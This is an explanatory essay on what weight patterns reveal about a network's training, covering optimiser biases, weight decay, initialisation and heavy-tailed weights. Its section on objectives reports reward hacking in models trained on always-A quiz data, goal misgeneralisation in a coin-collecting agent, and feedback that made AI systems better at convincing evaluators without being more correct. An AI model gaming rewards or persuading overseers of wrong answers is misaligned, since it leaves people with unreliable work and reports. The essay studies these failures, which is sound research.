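# Inferring Training Objectives from Patterns in Neural Network Weights

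## What it means to read a training objective from weights

Some neurons in image-classifying networks respond strongly to pictures of one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Training produces these neurons, but experiments suggest that the network doesn't need them to tell the classes apart. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models at Harvard University, explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* in September 2025 that performance improves when researchers intervene during training to keep such neurons from forming.

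People can try to infer what a network's training was for from many regularities in its weights, such as stripes across a layer or weights that a later round of training left unchanged. How reliable this inference is depends on how training sets the weights and on which of several meanings of "what the training was for" is intended.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called artificial neurons. The architecture determines how the units connect, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. A large language model has billions of weights. Their starting values, called the initialisation, are usually random, and training then changes them in many small steps.

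Each training step uses a measure of error called the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a batch of training examples and low when it does well. For a language model, the loss usually reflects how low a probability the model gave the word that came next. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss on that batch, and the learning rate controls the size of the move. The basic form of this procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, where "stochastic" means that each batch is a random sample of the data.

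Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient therefore moves about as far per step as a weight with a huge, steady one. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, regardless of the data.

Developers usually train language models in several stages, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way, but on a much smaller set of example answers that the developer wants it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more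 likely.

One training step, for one weight, looks like this:

w′ = round( w − η · ( ĝ + λ·w ) )

Here w is the old weight, w′ is the new one, η is the learning rate, ĝ is the gradient after the optimiser (SGD, Adam or another rule) has rescaled it, and λ is the strength of the decay. Rounding replaces the result with the nearest number the storage format can hold. One common format, bf16, uses 16 bits and keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. If a step is smaller than half the gap to the next storable number, the stored weight does not change. Many training set-ups keep a more precise copy of the weights for the arithmetic and round only the copy they run or publish.

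A pattern can enter through any part of this expression:

- The old weight w. Whatever the initialisation or an earlier stage put there stays until something moves it.
- The gradient inside ĝ. It depends on the loss, the data and the architecture all at once, and some patterns, such as the stripes known as weight banding in certain image classifiers, need the last two together.
- The rescaling that turns the gradient into ĝ. This belongs to the optimiser and decides which weights travel far.
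- The learning rate η. It normally follows a schedule, so the same gradient moves a weight further at some points of training than at others.
- The decay term λ·w. A weight with no gradient loses the fraction ηλ of its value at every step, and so fades.
- The rounding, which can erase small changes.

The number of training steps also matters, because a pattern may be present if training stops at one point and gone if it stops later. People who ask what training was for usually think only of the loss, which is just one part of one term.

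### Three meanings of "the objective"

The training objective is the loss that the developer sets the training procedure to lower, or the reward that the developer sets it to raise. Anyone with the training code can look it up. The effective objective is what the whole procedure favours, which includes the training objective and the biases added by the optimiser, weight decay, initial weights and stopping time. The learned goal is the aim, if any, that the trained model pursues.

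A network with two weights can show the difference between the training objective and the effective objective. If the network multiplies its input by a + b, and the loss is lowest when a + b = 1, the loss is the same at a = 0.5, b = 0.5 as at a = 0.9, b = 0.1. Both weights always receive the same gradient, so plain gradient descent ends at a = 0.5, b = 0.5 if both start at zero, but at a = 0.9, b = 0.1 if they start at a = 0.8, b = 0. With weight decay and enough steps, the weights converge to the same value, slightly below 0.5, from any start. If an observer finds equal weights and reports that training favoured balance, the report correctly describes the effective objective but not the training objective, which doesn't include balance.

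The learned goal can differ more visibly from the other two. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school-level maths problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train a range of language models on 1,266 of them. They rewarded the models for picking the correct option and keeping to the required format, and every label was right. In one version of the data, however, the correct option was always A. After training on that version, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A on about 99% of 135 test questions with shuffled options and got roughly 26% of them right, close to chance. The same model reached about 67% after training on shuffled options. Training on the always-A data therefore rewarded correct answers without giving the model the goal of answering correctly.

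The small model could still do some of the arithmetic. In 29% of its test responses, it worked out the right number and then selected a wrong option, usually A, according to a check that compared the last number in its written reasoning with the true answer. When a second language model judged the responses, the figure was 43%. The two measures differ widely (for the 3B model they give 19% and 66%), so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both rise sharply for both models.

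Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward and data kept high accuracy. Solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward, so something else in the procedure determined which one a model learned, and the outcome depended on the starting model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it.

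In the classic case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a video game agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and varied the training levels. An agent that had seen coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they lay. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so knowing the rule would not have been enough to predict which goal an agent would learn.

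Even an agent's behaviour takes care to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Whether a network has a learned goal is a separate question from what objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. It reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on a criterion it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a shape that keeps water in the bottle. The paper calls the training procedure's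 criterion the base objective and the criterion inside a searching model the mesa-objective. A model that always answers A may well be closer to the bottle cap, since a fixed habit explains its answers. On this definition, whether a model is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone, and this is one good reason to read weights.

The developer's intention is also distinct from the training objective, which can fail to capture it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

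### Spandrels and the adaptationist reply

Biologists have argued over the same kind of backward inference for more than a century. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known statement of the sceptical side. Its title refers to the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Mounting a dome this way unavoidably creates spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces where two arches meet at a right angle. Mosaicists filled each of the four with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below. They were decorating spaces that the construction had already created, though the figures fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them.

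Gould and Lewontin accused their fellow evolutionary biologists of routinely making the visitor's mistake. They argued that these biologists split an organism into traits, explained each trait by its advantage, and replaced any explanation that failed with another of the same type. This approach confuses a trait's current use with the reason it arose. *Tyrannosaurus* surely used its tiny front legs for something, but it inherited them from ancestors with longer ones, and the shrinkage may simply have accompanied the growth of the head and hind limbs.

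Gould and Lewontin give an example of a study that lacked a control. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two bluebird nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning male was aggressive towards the dummy and his mate the first time, and progressively less so later. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery when it threatens their paternity. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might have recognised the dummy from earlier trials, and that showing it to a male for the first time after laying would test this. Another group repeated the work on a related species, found no such aggression towards females, and then proposed a new adaptive story to explain both results.

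The alternatives that Gould and Lewontin list have fairly close counterparts in the training step. Chance can fix a trait, much as a random initialisation can fix which neuron does which job. Selection on one part can change another, as a gradient on one weight depends on the values of others. Several solutions can also be equally good, in which case history determines which one appears. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* on windy Bahamian coasts almost always have white, thick, squat shells, but they reach that form through twelve different combinations of growth pathways. Looking for a design advantage in one island's combination is like looking for one in the values 0.9 and 0.1 that the two-weight network above reached.

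The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* separates three positions that critics tend to confuse: that natural selection is a sufficient explanation of most traits, that adaptation is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that looking for adaptation first is the most efficient way to do research. A biologist can hold the third and reject the first. Such biologists build optimality models to calculate the trait value that would maximise fitness under stated constraints, then compare it with what the animals have. A mismatch can reveal a constraint that nobody had noticed. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues for separating the use of these models from any belief that selection is all-powerful.

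The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober turned this into a protocol, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They compare a model that includes only selection with one that also includes influences such as chance or developmental constraint. Selection suffices as an explanation only if the selection-only model fits quantitatively, and equally well across individuals, and the richer model does not. This standard is so demanding that their literature search found only four analyses with the necessary ingredients. Other philosophers object that the richer model will tend to fit better just because it is more complex.

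Adaptationists assume that a complex trait exists because it is useful. In *Constraints on Perfection*, Richard Dawkins recalls that when Adrian Wenner denied that honeybees use the information in one another's dances, he could not believe that an animal would do something so complex and demanding for nothing. Dawkins was right, but he concedes that his certainty would have kept him from running the experiments that settled the dispute. Similarly, "this pattern is here because it lowers the loss" is a good first hypothesis about weights, provided that somebody tests it against a rival.

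### Interpretability creationism

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient, Saphra criticizes many of them for examining only the final state of a model and ignoring how it developed. She compares the results to just-so stories, like the folk tale that explains how the leopard got its spots. Among other things, she objects to reading syntax into patterns of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to each other.

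The essay describes several ways a striking feature can mislead. The feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but not by the end. This is plausible because models change so much during training. Language models at first behave roughly like tables of short word sequences, and their behaviour becomes more grammatical later. A feature may also have been a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light had to precede the eye, or it may be a side effect that never did anything.

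Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which she and her co-authors repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random seeds. The finished models fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently to new data. The researchers suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse region of the loss surface, but the worse cluster might simply have contained slow runs that would eventually leave it. To distinguish these explanations, they needed checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These showed that models at the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others did move to the better cluster. Saphra therefore proposes running the same analysis on several checkpoints as well as the last. She adds that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims about a finished model don't require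 its training history.

By 2025 she had refined this point into a distinction between how a model works and why it works that way. She told Quanta Magazine that removing a neuron may ruin a model's French, but the neuron may interact with so much else that the damage is little guide to its role. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training. She and her colleagues saw this in one type of language model, whose performance on difficult grammar rose rapidly right after an internal structure formed. She also makes use of random variation between training runs, because a structure that accompanies a behaviour across many seeds is better evidence than anything found in a single model.

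### Where the analogy with evolution fails

Saphra acknowledges that SGD is not literally evolution. Evolution works on a population in which variants arise regardless of their usefulness and some leave more offspring than others, whereas training usually adjusts a single set of weights, using the gradient to determine which way to change each one. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example of creatures whose goals differ from what evolution selects for, since people may choose not to have children. They warn in a footnote that the comparison between evolution and training does not hold up under close scrutiny.

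It is unclear which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, compare training to development, the growth of a single organism from its instructions. For them, evolution happens in the population of algorithms that researchers copy and modify. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) likewise treats training as nurture, and the architecture and much of the initialisation as genetic inheritance. If they are right, the closest biological analogue of a weight pattern is a trait that an individual acquires as it grows. Gould and Lewontin describe such traits in sponges and corals, which suit the currents around them largely because the current shapes each colony. Genetically identical members of a colony take different forms in different spots. These forms do fit their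 surroundings, but selection among variants did not directly produce that fit.

Researchers who study networks have two further advantages over biologists. First, developers write down the loss, whereas nobody wrote down fitness, so the training objective is often known and the open question is which other factor produced a given pattern in the weights. Second, biologists have poor access to the past, while a network's developers can save checkpoints, change one term of the training step and run the training again. Outsiders often cannot do this, because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

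## Marks left by the optimiser, weight decay and the starting point

Keeping the loss and the data fixed while changing the rest of the training procedure can show what else shapes the weights. Even a problem small enough to solve by hand then gives several different solutions.

### One data point, three answers

A linear model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with target 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero loss, so all these pairs are equally good under the training objective.

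The gradient is the current error times (1, 2). The error shrinks during training, but the direction stays the same, so gradient descent can only move the weights along (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights pass through points of the form (t, 2t) and stop when t + 4t = 1, at (0.2, 0.4). At (1, 1), the prediction is 3, which is too high, so weights that start there move back to (1 − t, 1 − 2t). The prediction is then 3 − 5t, which equals 1 when t = 0.4, at (0.6, 0.2).

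Adam takes a different path because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. This example leaves out the small stabilising constant that real implementations add to the divisor. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so its divisor is also twice as large, and both weights move by the same amount at every step. From (0, 0), Adam passes through points of the form (s, s) and settles where s + 2s = 1, at (1/3, 1/3).

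| Procedure | Start | End | Length of the weight vector | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Adam without its constant | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The weights (0.2, 0.4) have the same 1:2 ratio as the input because training used gradient descent and started at zero. Adam reaches the same loss with a ratio of 1:1, and gradient descent from another start reaches it with 3:1. Someone who saw only the weights (0.2, 0.4) might wrongly conclude that the loss rewards weights proportional to the inputs.

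The result for gradient descent holds for every linear model with more weights than examples, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only leave the start in directions that the inputs span. Exactly one zero-loss solution lies within reach, and it is the closest one because the path to it is perpendicular to the set of solutions. From a start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest length, or minimum norm:

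w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where X holds one example per row and y holds the targets. In the worked example XXᵀ = 5, which gives (1, 2)/5 again. The learning rate and the batch size make no difference to this end point, and neither does momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if the weights start at zero.

Other optimisers lack this robustness. Gunasekar and colleagues used the same data point to study natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by a matrix that depends on the current weights. Runs that started from (1, 1) and differed only in their learning rate ended at different points on the zero-loss line.

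For Adam, a general formula is hard to find, but *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) solves a special case. It replaces each entry of Xᵀy with its sign, +1 or −1. If some multiple of the resulting vector fits all the data, Adam started from zero converges to that multiple, whose non-zero weights all have the same size. The proof shows that if the weights have equal size at one step, they have equal size at the next. In the worked example, Xᵀy = (1, 2), so the signs are (1, 1), and one third of that vector fits the data.

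### When the choice of solution changes behaviour

Wilson and colleagues also built a classification problem in which whether the model works depends on the optimiser. The first feature of every example equals its label, +1 or −1, and the next two always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example shares, and each negative example has five. Most examples are positive.

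Adam gives the first three features the same positive weight, τ. A new example shares only those three features with the training data, so its score is (τ × label) + 2τ. This score is positive whether the label is +1 or −1, so the model classifies every new example as positive, even though it fits the training data perfectly. Gradient descent also fits the training data, but classifies every new example correctly.

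The problem is artificial, and minimum-norm solutions are not better in general. Wilson and colleagues did find that Adam and its relatives generalised worse than SGD on four practical tasks. But a reply, *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018), constructed problems where gradient descent found the minimum-norm solution and adaptive methods found a different one that did better on new data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD and Adam on neural networks and found that SGD tends to rely on the simplest features that fit the training data, while Adam learns a richer set. Which tendency helps depends on the data, and none of these tendencies appears in the loss.

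In deeper networks, knowing which optimiser was used may not be enough to predict the kind of solution it favours. Common classification losses never reach zero at finite weights, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the loss further. Theorists therefore study the direction in which the weights grow. They often describe it as the direction that maximises a margin, the score by which the classifier gets its worst training example right once the weights have been scaled to a standard size. For gradient descent, "size" means the length of the weight vector, while earlier work on Adam found that it means the largest absolute value of any weight.

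*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that the largest-weight result for Adam depends on the learning-rate schedule. The paper lets the learning rate follow tᵅ, where t is time, and considers networks in which multiplying all weights by z multiplies the output by zᴸ. For a plain linear or ReLU network without bias terms, L is the number of layers. The result holds if α is below 1/L − 1, which means the learning rate decays rapidly. It fails if α is above 1/L − 1/2, which includes a constant learning rate in any network with more than two layers. For the simplest deep linear networks, with one unit per layer, the paper proves that no fixed measure of size describes which solutions Adam tends toward. For wider linear networks, it rules out every convex measure, including any squared norm.

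The cause is the divisor in Adam's update. Under these schedules, the relative sizes of the divisors for different weights settle at values that depend on the path the run took. Each run then maximises its own margin, and different starting weights can lead to different final directions on the same two data points. The proofs cover Adam without its stabilising constant, trained on the full dataset for an unlimited time, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a language model that sees most of its data once. Still, they make it risky to treat a particular pattern in the weights as Adam's signature without knowing the schedule.

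### Adam and the coordinate axes

Adam treats each weight separately, so its result depends on the choice of coordinate axes. If the axes in the worked example are rotated until the input lies along the first one, the input becomes (√5, 0), and the loss is the same function in different coordinates. Only the first weight now has a gradient, so Adam moves only that weight and stops at (1/√5, 0). In the old coordinates this is (0.2, 0.4), the point gradient descent reaches whichever axes are used, instead of the (1/3, 1/3) that Adam reached before the rotation.

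This is visible in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared vector called the residual stream. Rotating this vector changes almost nothing if the matrices that read from it and write to it are rotated to match. The architecture therefore gives no coordinate a special role, yet Elhage and colleagues (2023) found that features in trained transformers line up with the coordinate axes, and they attributed the alignment to Adam.

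Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had a similar suspicion at about the same time. Their *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) examines Pythia, a family of open models for which EleutherAI released many checkpoints. A few activations in the residual stream grew far larger than the rest. They appeared within the first few layers, stayed roughly the same size through the middle and shrank near the end. The researchers suspected an interaction between Adam's rescaling and the network's normalisation layers, which bring activations to a standard scale. But they also thought that such a regular rise and fall might mean the outliers had a computational purpose. Their plots are compatible with both ideas, and an outlier could also begin as a side effect of Adam and later acquire a use.

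*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes how Adam drifts among solutions after the loss has almost stopped falling. In its account, the drift reduces a measure of how sharply the loss curves, the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). This description has a clear meaning only if the Hessian is diagonal, so that the curvature along one weight does not involve the others. In a simple network that met this condition, Adam's bias helped it recover a true solution in which most weights were zero. Without the condition, the same bias can make generalisation worse. Adam's bias towards the axes of weight space therefore helps when the structure in the data follows those axes.

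Retraining with an optimiser that has no preferred axes, such as SGD, is a direct way to check whether a special coordinate comes from Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each weight matrix as a whole, also has no preferred axes, at least in its idealised form, because rotating the gradient matrix only rotates its update.

### Why weights settle at a particular size

In many language models, the overall size of a weight matrix mostly reflects the learning rate and the weight decay, so a large matrix is not necessarily an important one.

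The calculation comes from Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*. Consider a layer with n weights, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Leaving out rounding, the training step given earlier becomes

w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

with η for the learning rate, λ for the decay and u for the rescaled gradient. Each batch is a random sample, so suppose that u is mostly noise. Noise has no systematic relation to the current weights, which makes u perpendicular to w on average. Adam also rescales each entry of u to a typical size of about 1, so the squared length of u is about n. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

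‖w′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²n

The noise adds η²n to the squared length at every step, while the decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The growth is constant and the shrinkage increases with the length, so the two eventually balance. Setting them equal gives

‖w‖ = √(ηn / 2λ)

A typical single weight therefore has size √(η/2λ). With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, that is about 0.07. Making the learning rate four times as large, or the decay four times weaker, doubles it. Neither the data nor the loss appears in the formula. (With momentum, each gradient contributes to many later steps. Kosson and colleagues add up those contributions and reach the same balance.)

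Normalisation layers strengthen the effect. If a layer's output passes through normalisation, doubling all the layer's weights may leave the network's output unchanged, in which case the loss does not push their overall size up or down. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size grows anyway, because a step perpendicular to the weight vector always lengthens it.

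Weight decay has a second effect through this balance. The longer the weight vector, the less a step of a given size turns it. At equilibrium, the angle per step depends on the product ηλ, while the length depends on the ratio η/λ. The weights in two runs can therefore turn equally fast but end up quite different in size. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested a related prediction on a 124-million-parameter language model. One run used a weight decay of 0.1 and the other used none, so the second run's weight norm grew faster. When the experimenters adjusted only the second run's learning rate to compensate for its larger weights, its loss followed the same course as the first run's.

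For SGD with momentum, Kosson and colleagues derive a fourth root instead of a square root, and for Adam with a penalty on large weights inside the loss, they derive a cube root. Both formulas also contain the size of the gradient, so the data can affect the result. The weights also take time to balance. With the settings above, the gap between their squared length and its balanced value shrinks to about a third every 5,000 steps. If the learning rate changes, so does the length at which the weights would balance. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) warns that a simple model of this type does not accurately predict the length during real training, although the model's equilibrium value remains informative.

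### Sizes that the data did not choose

In *Learnable Multipliers* (January 2026), Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues from the team behind the Falcon language models tested how far real networks follow this account. They argue that the optimiser's settings determine the norms of weight matrices, which prevents the network from learning the scale that would suit its data.

Their first experiment varied the ratio of learning rate to weight decay for a language model's final matrix, which converts internal features into a score for each possible next token. They kept their product fixed so that the matrix would rotate at the same speed in every run. The matrix's norm followed the square-root rule. When nothing else in the model could correct the scale of the scores, the loss became clearly worse at extreme ratios. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied the matrix, the loss stayed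 stable because the multiplier grew or shrank to compensate.

They also ran AdamW on pure noise, with the same weight decay and learning-rate schedule as the real run. This works as a null model for the norm because there is no data to learn from. Under strong weight decay, the simulated norm matched the real model's norm throughout training, and under weak decay the two were close. The multipliers did not behave like their own noise simulation at all, probably because a multiplier's gradient sums over a whole matrix, row or column, which averages out much of the noise.

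The one exception occurred when the settings implied a very small final matrix and no multiplier was available. In that case, the loss raised the norm above its predicted value. Such a departure is more informative than the norm alone because it shows an effect of the training objective on the matrix's size. An observer would need to know the learning rate and weight decay to notice it.

Velikanov and colleagues then gave every row and column of the matrices its own multiplier. The sizes of the rows, which had been nearly uniform within each layer, spread out widely. In a related run with one multiplier per matrix, later layers made larger contributions to the residual stream. With the multipliers, the average benchmark score of a model with about half a billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, rose from 30.80% to 32.01% with Adam and from 31.88% to 32.98% with Muon. Each gain is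 about as large as the gain from replacing Adam with Muon. The near-uniform rows of the ordinary model are therefore not good evidence that balanced features lower the loss, since the rows became less uniform and the scores improved once the multipliers allowed it.

The multipliers introduced another arbitrary pattern. Attention multiplies two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, so doubling one and halving the other does not change the output. During training, the product of the query and key multipliers stayed stable while their ratio drifted a long way. This drift eventually made training unstable, partly because low-precision formats such as bf16 handle extreme values poorly. A small amount of weight decay on the multipliers stopped the drift.

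Two other groups changed the size of the weights in different ways. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, held the norm of each matrix at its initial value. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match the loss that Muon reached with this change, and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. Hägele and colleagues fixed the norm of each matrix's direction and learned separate magnitudes for its rows and columns, which improved on well-tuned versions of both Adam and Muon. Kosson also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent of the original theory, but the Falcon and Wen results come from other teams.

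Some developers now choose the norm deliberately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the equilibrium formula to adjust the learning rate and weight decay together, so that the predicted norm stays the same while the speed of learning varies.

### How long the starting point remains visible

In the linear example, gradient descent never removes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the data. A network that multiplies two weights together also preserves a quantity set by its starting weights. Suppose that it predicts ab for an input of 1 and that the target is 1. With very small steps, the change in a is b times some factor, and the change in b is a times the same factor. So a² and b² change by equal amounts, and their difference stays constant. A run that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1. A run that starts at a = 2, b = 0 ends near a = 2.06, b =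 0.49. Both have zero loss, but the unequal final weights of the second run show that its starting weights were also unequal.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked whether realistic training leaves such a record. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 different scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. They measured "initialisation memory" as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the scales.

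With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every initialisation scale reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. The final norm of the weights also still depended on the initial norm. Under the same conditions, the gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, and weights that started with different norms moved towards a common range. Plain Adam used no weight decay in these runs, so decay cannot explain its small gap.

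Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. A learning rate ten times higher reduced the gap only to 23.8 points, but adding a strong penalty on large weights at that rate reduced it to 0.3. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, left no measurable gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy. The low-rate SGD runs were a deliberately extreme baseline, and the paper concludes that how much a network remembers of its initialisation depends on the whole training recipe.

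The two-weight network suggests why the number of epochs matters so little. Weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b² at a rate proportional to ηλ per step. Adam's rescaling makes a² and b² change by unequal amounts, which alters the difference at a rate proportional to η. SGD without decay alters it only through the finite size of its steps, and the part of this effect that comes from sampling batches is proportional to η² divided by the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.001, η² is one millionth, so even 5,000 epochs are estimated to change the difference very little. The curves of sensitivity to the starting scale for different batch sizes approximately coincided when plotted against these accumulated quantities instead of epochs.

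The findings of Das and colleagues are compatible with Gronich and Vardi's proof that Adam's final direction can depend on where it starts. The experiments measured only how test accuracy responds to the overall scale of the initial weights, and Adam could erase that dependence while preserving many other details of the start. They also cover only one family of image classifiers on one dataset. Das and colleagues point to recent work on language models where the random seed still mattered after pretraining and fine-tuning. An odd balance between layers could therefore have been present before training began, particularly if the developers used a low learning rate and little weight decay.

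### Heavy tails and what they indicate

Training also changes the overall distribution of the weights. Most language models start with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Conjecture's researchers tracked the weights of Pythia models during training and found that the distributions became heavy-tailed, with more weights close to zero and many more extreme ones. This shift happened within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps in the layers that process each token separately, and around step 20,000 in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values for attention.

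Word frequencies in text are heavy-tailed too, since a few words are very common and most are rare. The researchers suggested that the weights might be adapting to this property of the data, and that the early shift implied the new shape was in some sense ideal. But they noted that the matrix producing the output of attention stayed mostly Gaussian, even though it was part of the same model and went through the same training. No standard distribution fit the weights well, including the power law usually used to describe word frequencies.

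In a follow-up, Conjecture proposed that the shape comes mainly from the architecture. The researchers built an untrained toy network in which every layer multiplied its input by a random Gaussian matrix and added the result to the residual stream. A signal can pass through or around each layer, so the output is a sum over many paths, some of which multiply many random matrices together. Products of Gaussian numbers are not Gaussian, because they are more often close to zero and occasionally very large. At a depth of 10 to 20 layers, the distribution in the toy network looked much like the distribution of singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions) in a trained Pythia model with 16 layers.

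The resemblance is suggestive, but the toy model describes how signals combine in a random network, not why training should push individual weight matrices towards the same shape. It also implies that matrices in later layers, which have less depth ahead of them, should be closer to Gaussian. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Pythia model, this was approximately true of matrices that write to the residual stream, but matrices that read from it stayed about the same or developed heavier tails in later layers.

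The same post compared Pythia models trained on ordinary data with versions trained after duplicate documents were removed. The researchers say they compared many of the graphs by eye. Almost all the qualitative patterns matched, although one shift in the attention weights was sharper in the deduplicated model. This shows that the pattern is repeatable, but it provides little evidence about whether the data cause it, because removing duplicates leaves the statistics of language largely intact. Training the same architecture on text with an artificially even distribution of words would be a better test.

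Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney interpreted heavy tails more ambitiously, as a sign of how well a network has learned. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (Hirst and Ramgoolam, 2025) describes this work as treating heavy-tailed spectra as indicators of a network's capacity and ability to generalise. If the claim is right, an observer could judge the quality of training from the weights, without test data. The Gaussian attention outputs in Pythia are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this claim, which would imply that they were poorly trained while other parts of the same model were trained well.

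Hirst and Ramgoolam's results show that a network can learn while its weights stay close to a Gaussian description. They trained many small networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied the weight matrices as a group. After training, a model in which every weight is an independent Gaussian draw fitted poorly. A Gaussian model with 13 parameters, which allows weights in the same row or column to be correlated, fitted well throughout training. Training had changed how the weights relate to one another more than the type of distribution they came from. But these networks were much smaller than language models, and wider layers showed specific departures from the Gaussian model. The test also compared averages of products of up to four weights, so it could miss a few extreme values in a single matrix.

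## Patterns caused by architecture and data together

Conjecture's comparison of language models could not determine whether heavy-tailed weights come from the architecture or from the training text. Researchers studied two other patterns, stripes in image classifiers and attention sinks in language models, by changing the architecture and the data separately, and found that each pattern depends on both.

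### Stripes in the last layer

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. These weights form a small grid, such as 5×5, with one number per input channel at each grid position. Each channel maps where one feature, such as a curve or a patch of fur, occurs in the image.

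Later layers have hundreds of input channels, too many to display. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reduce them to three with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights as mixtures of a few shared groups of channels. They show the three groups as red, green and blue, so each neuron's weights become a small coloured picture. In the middle of the classifier InceptionV1, these pictures show varied spatial shapes, but near the end, many neurons have horizontal stripes.

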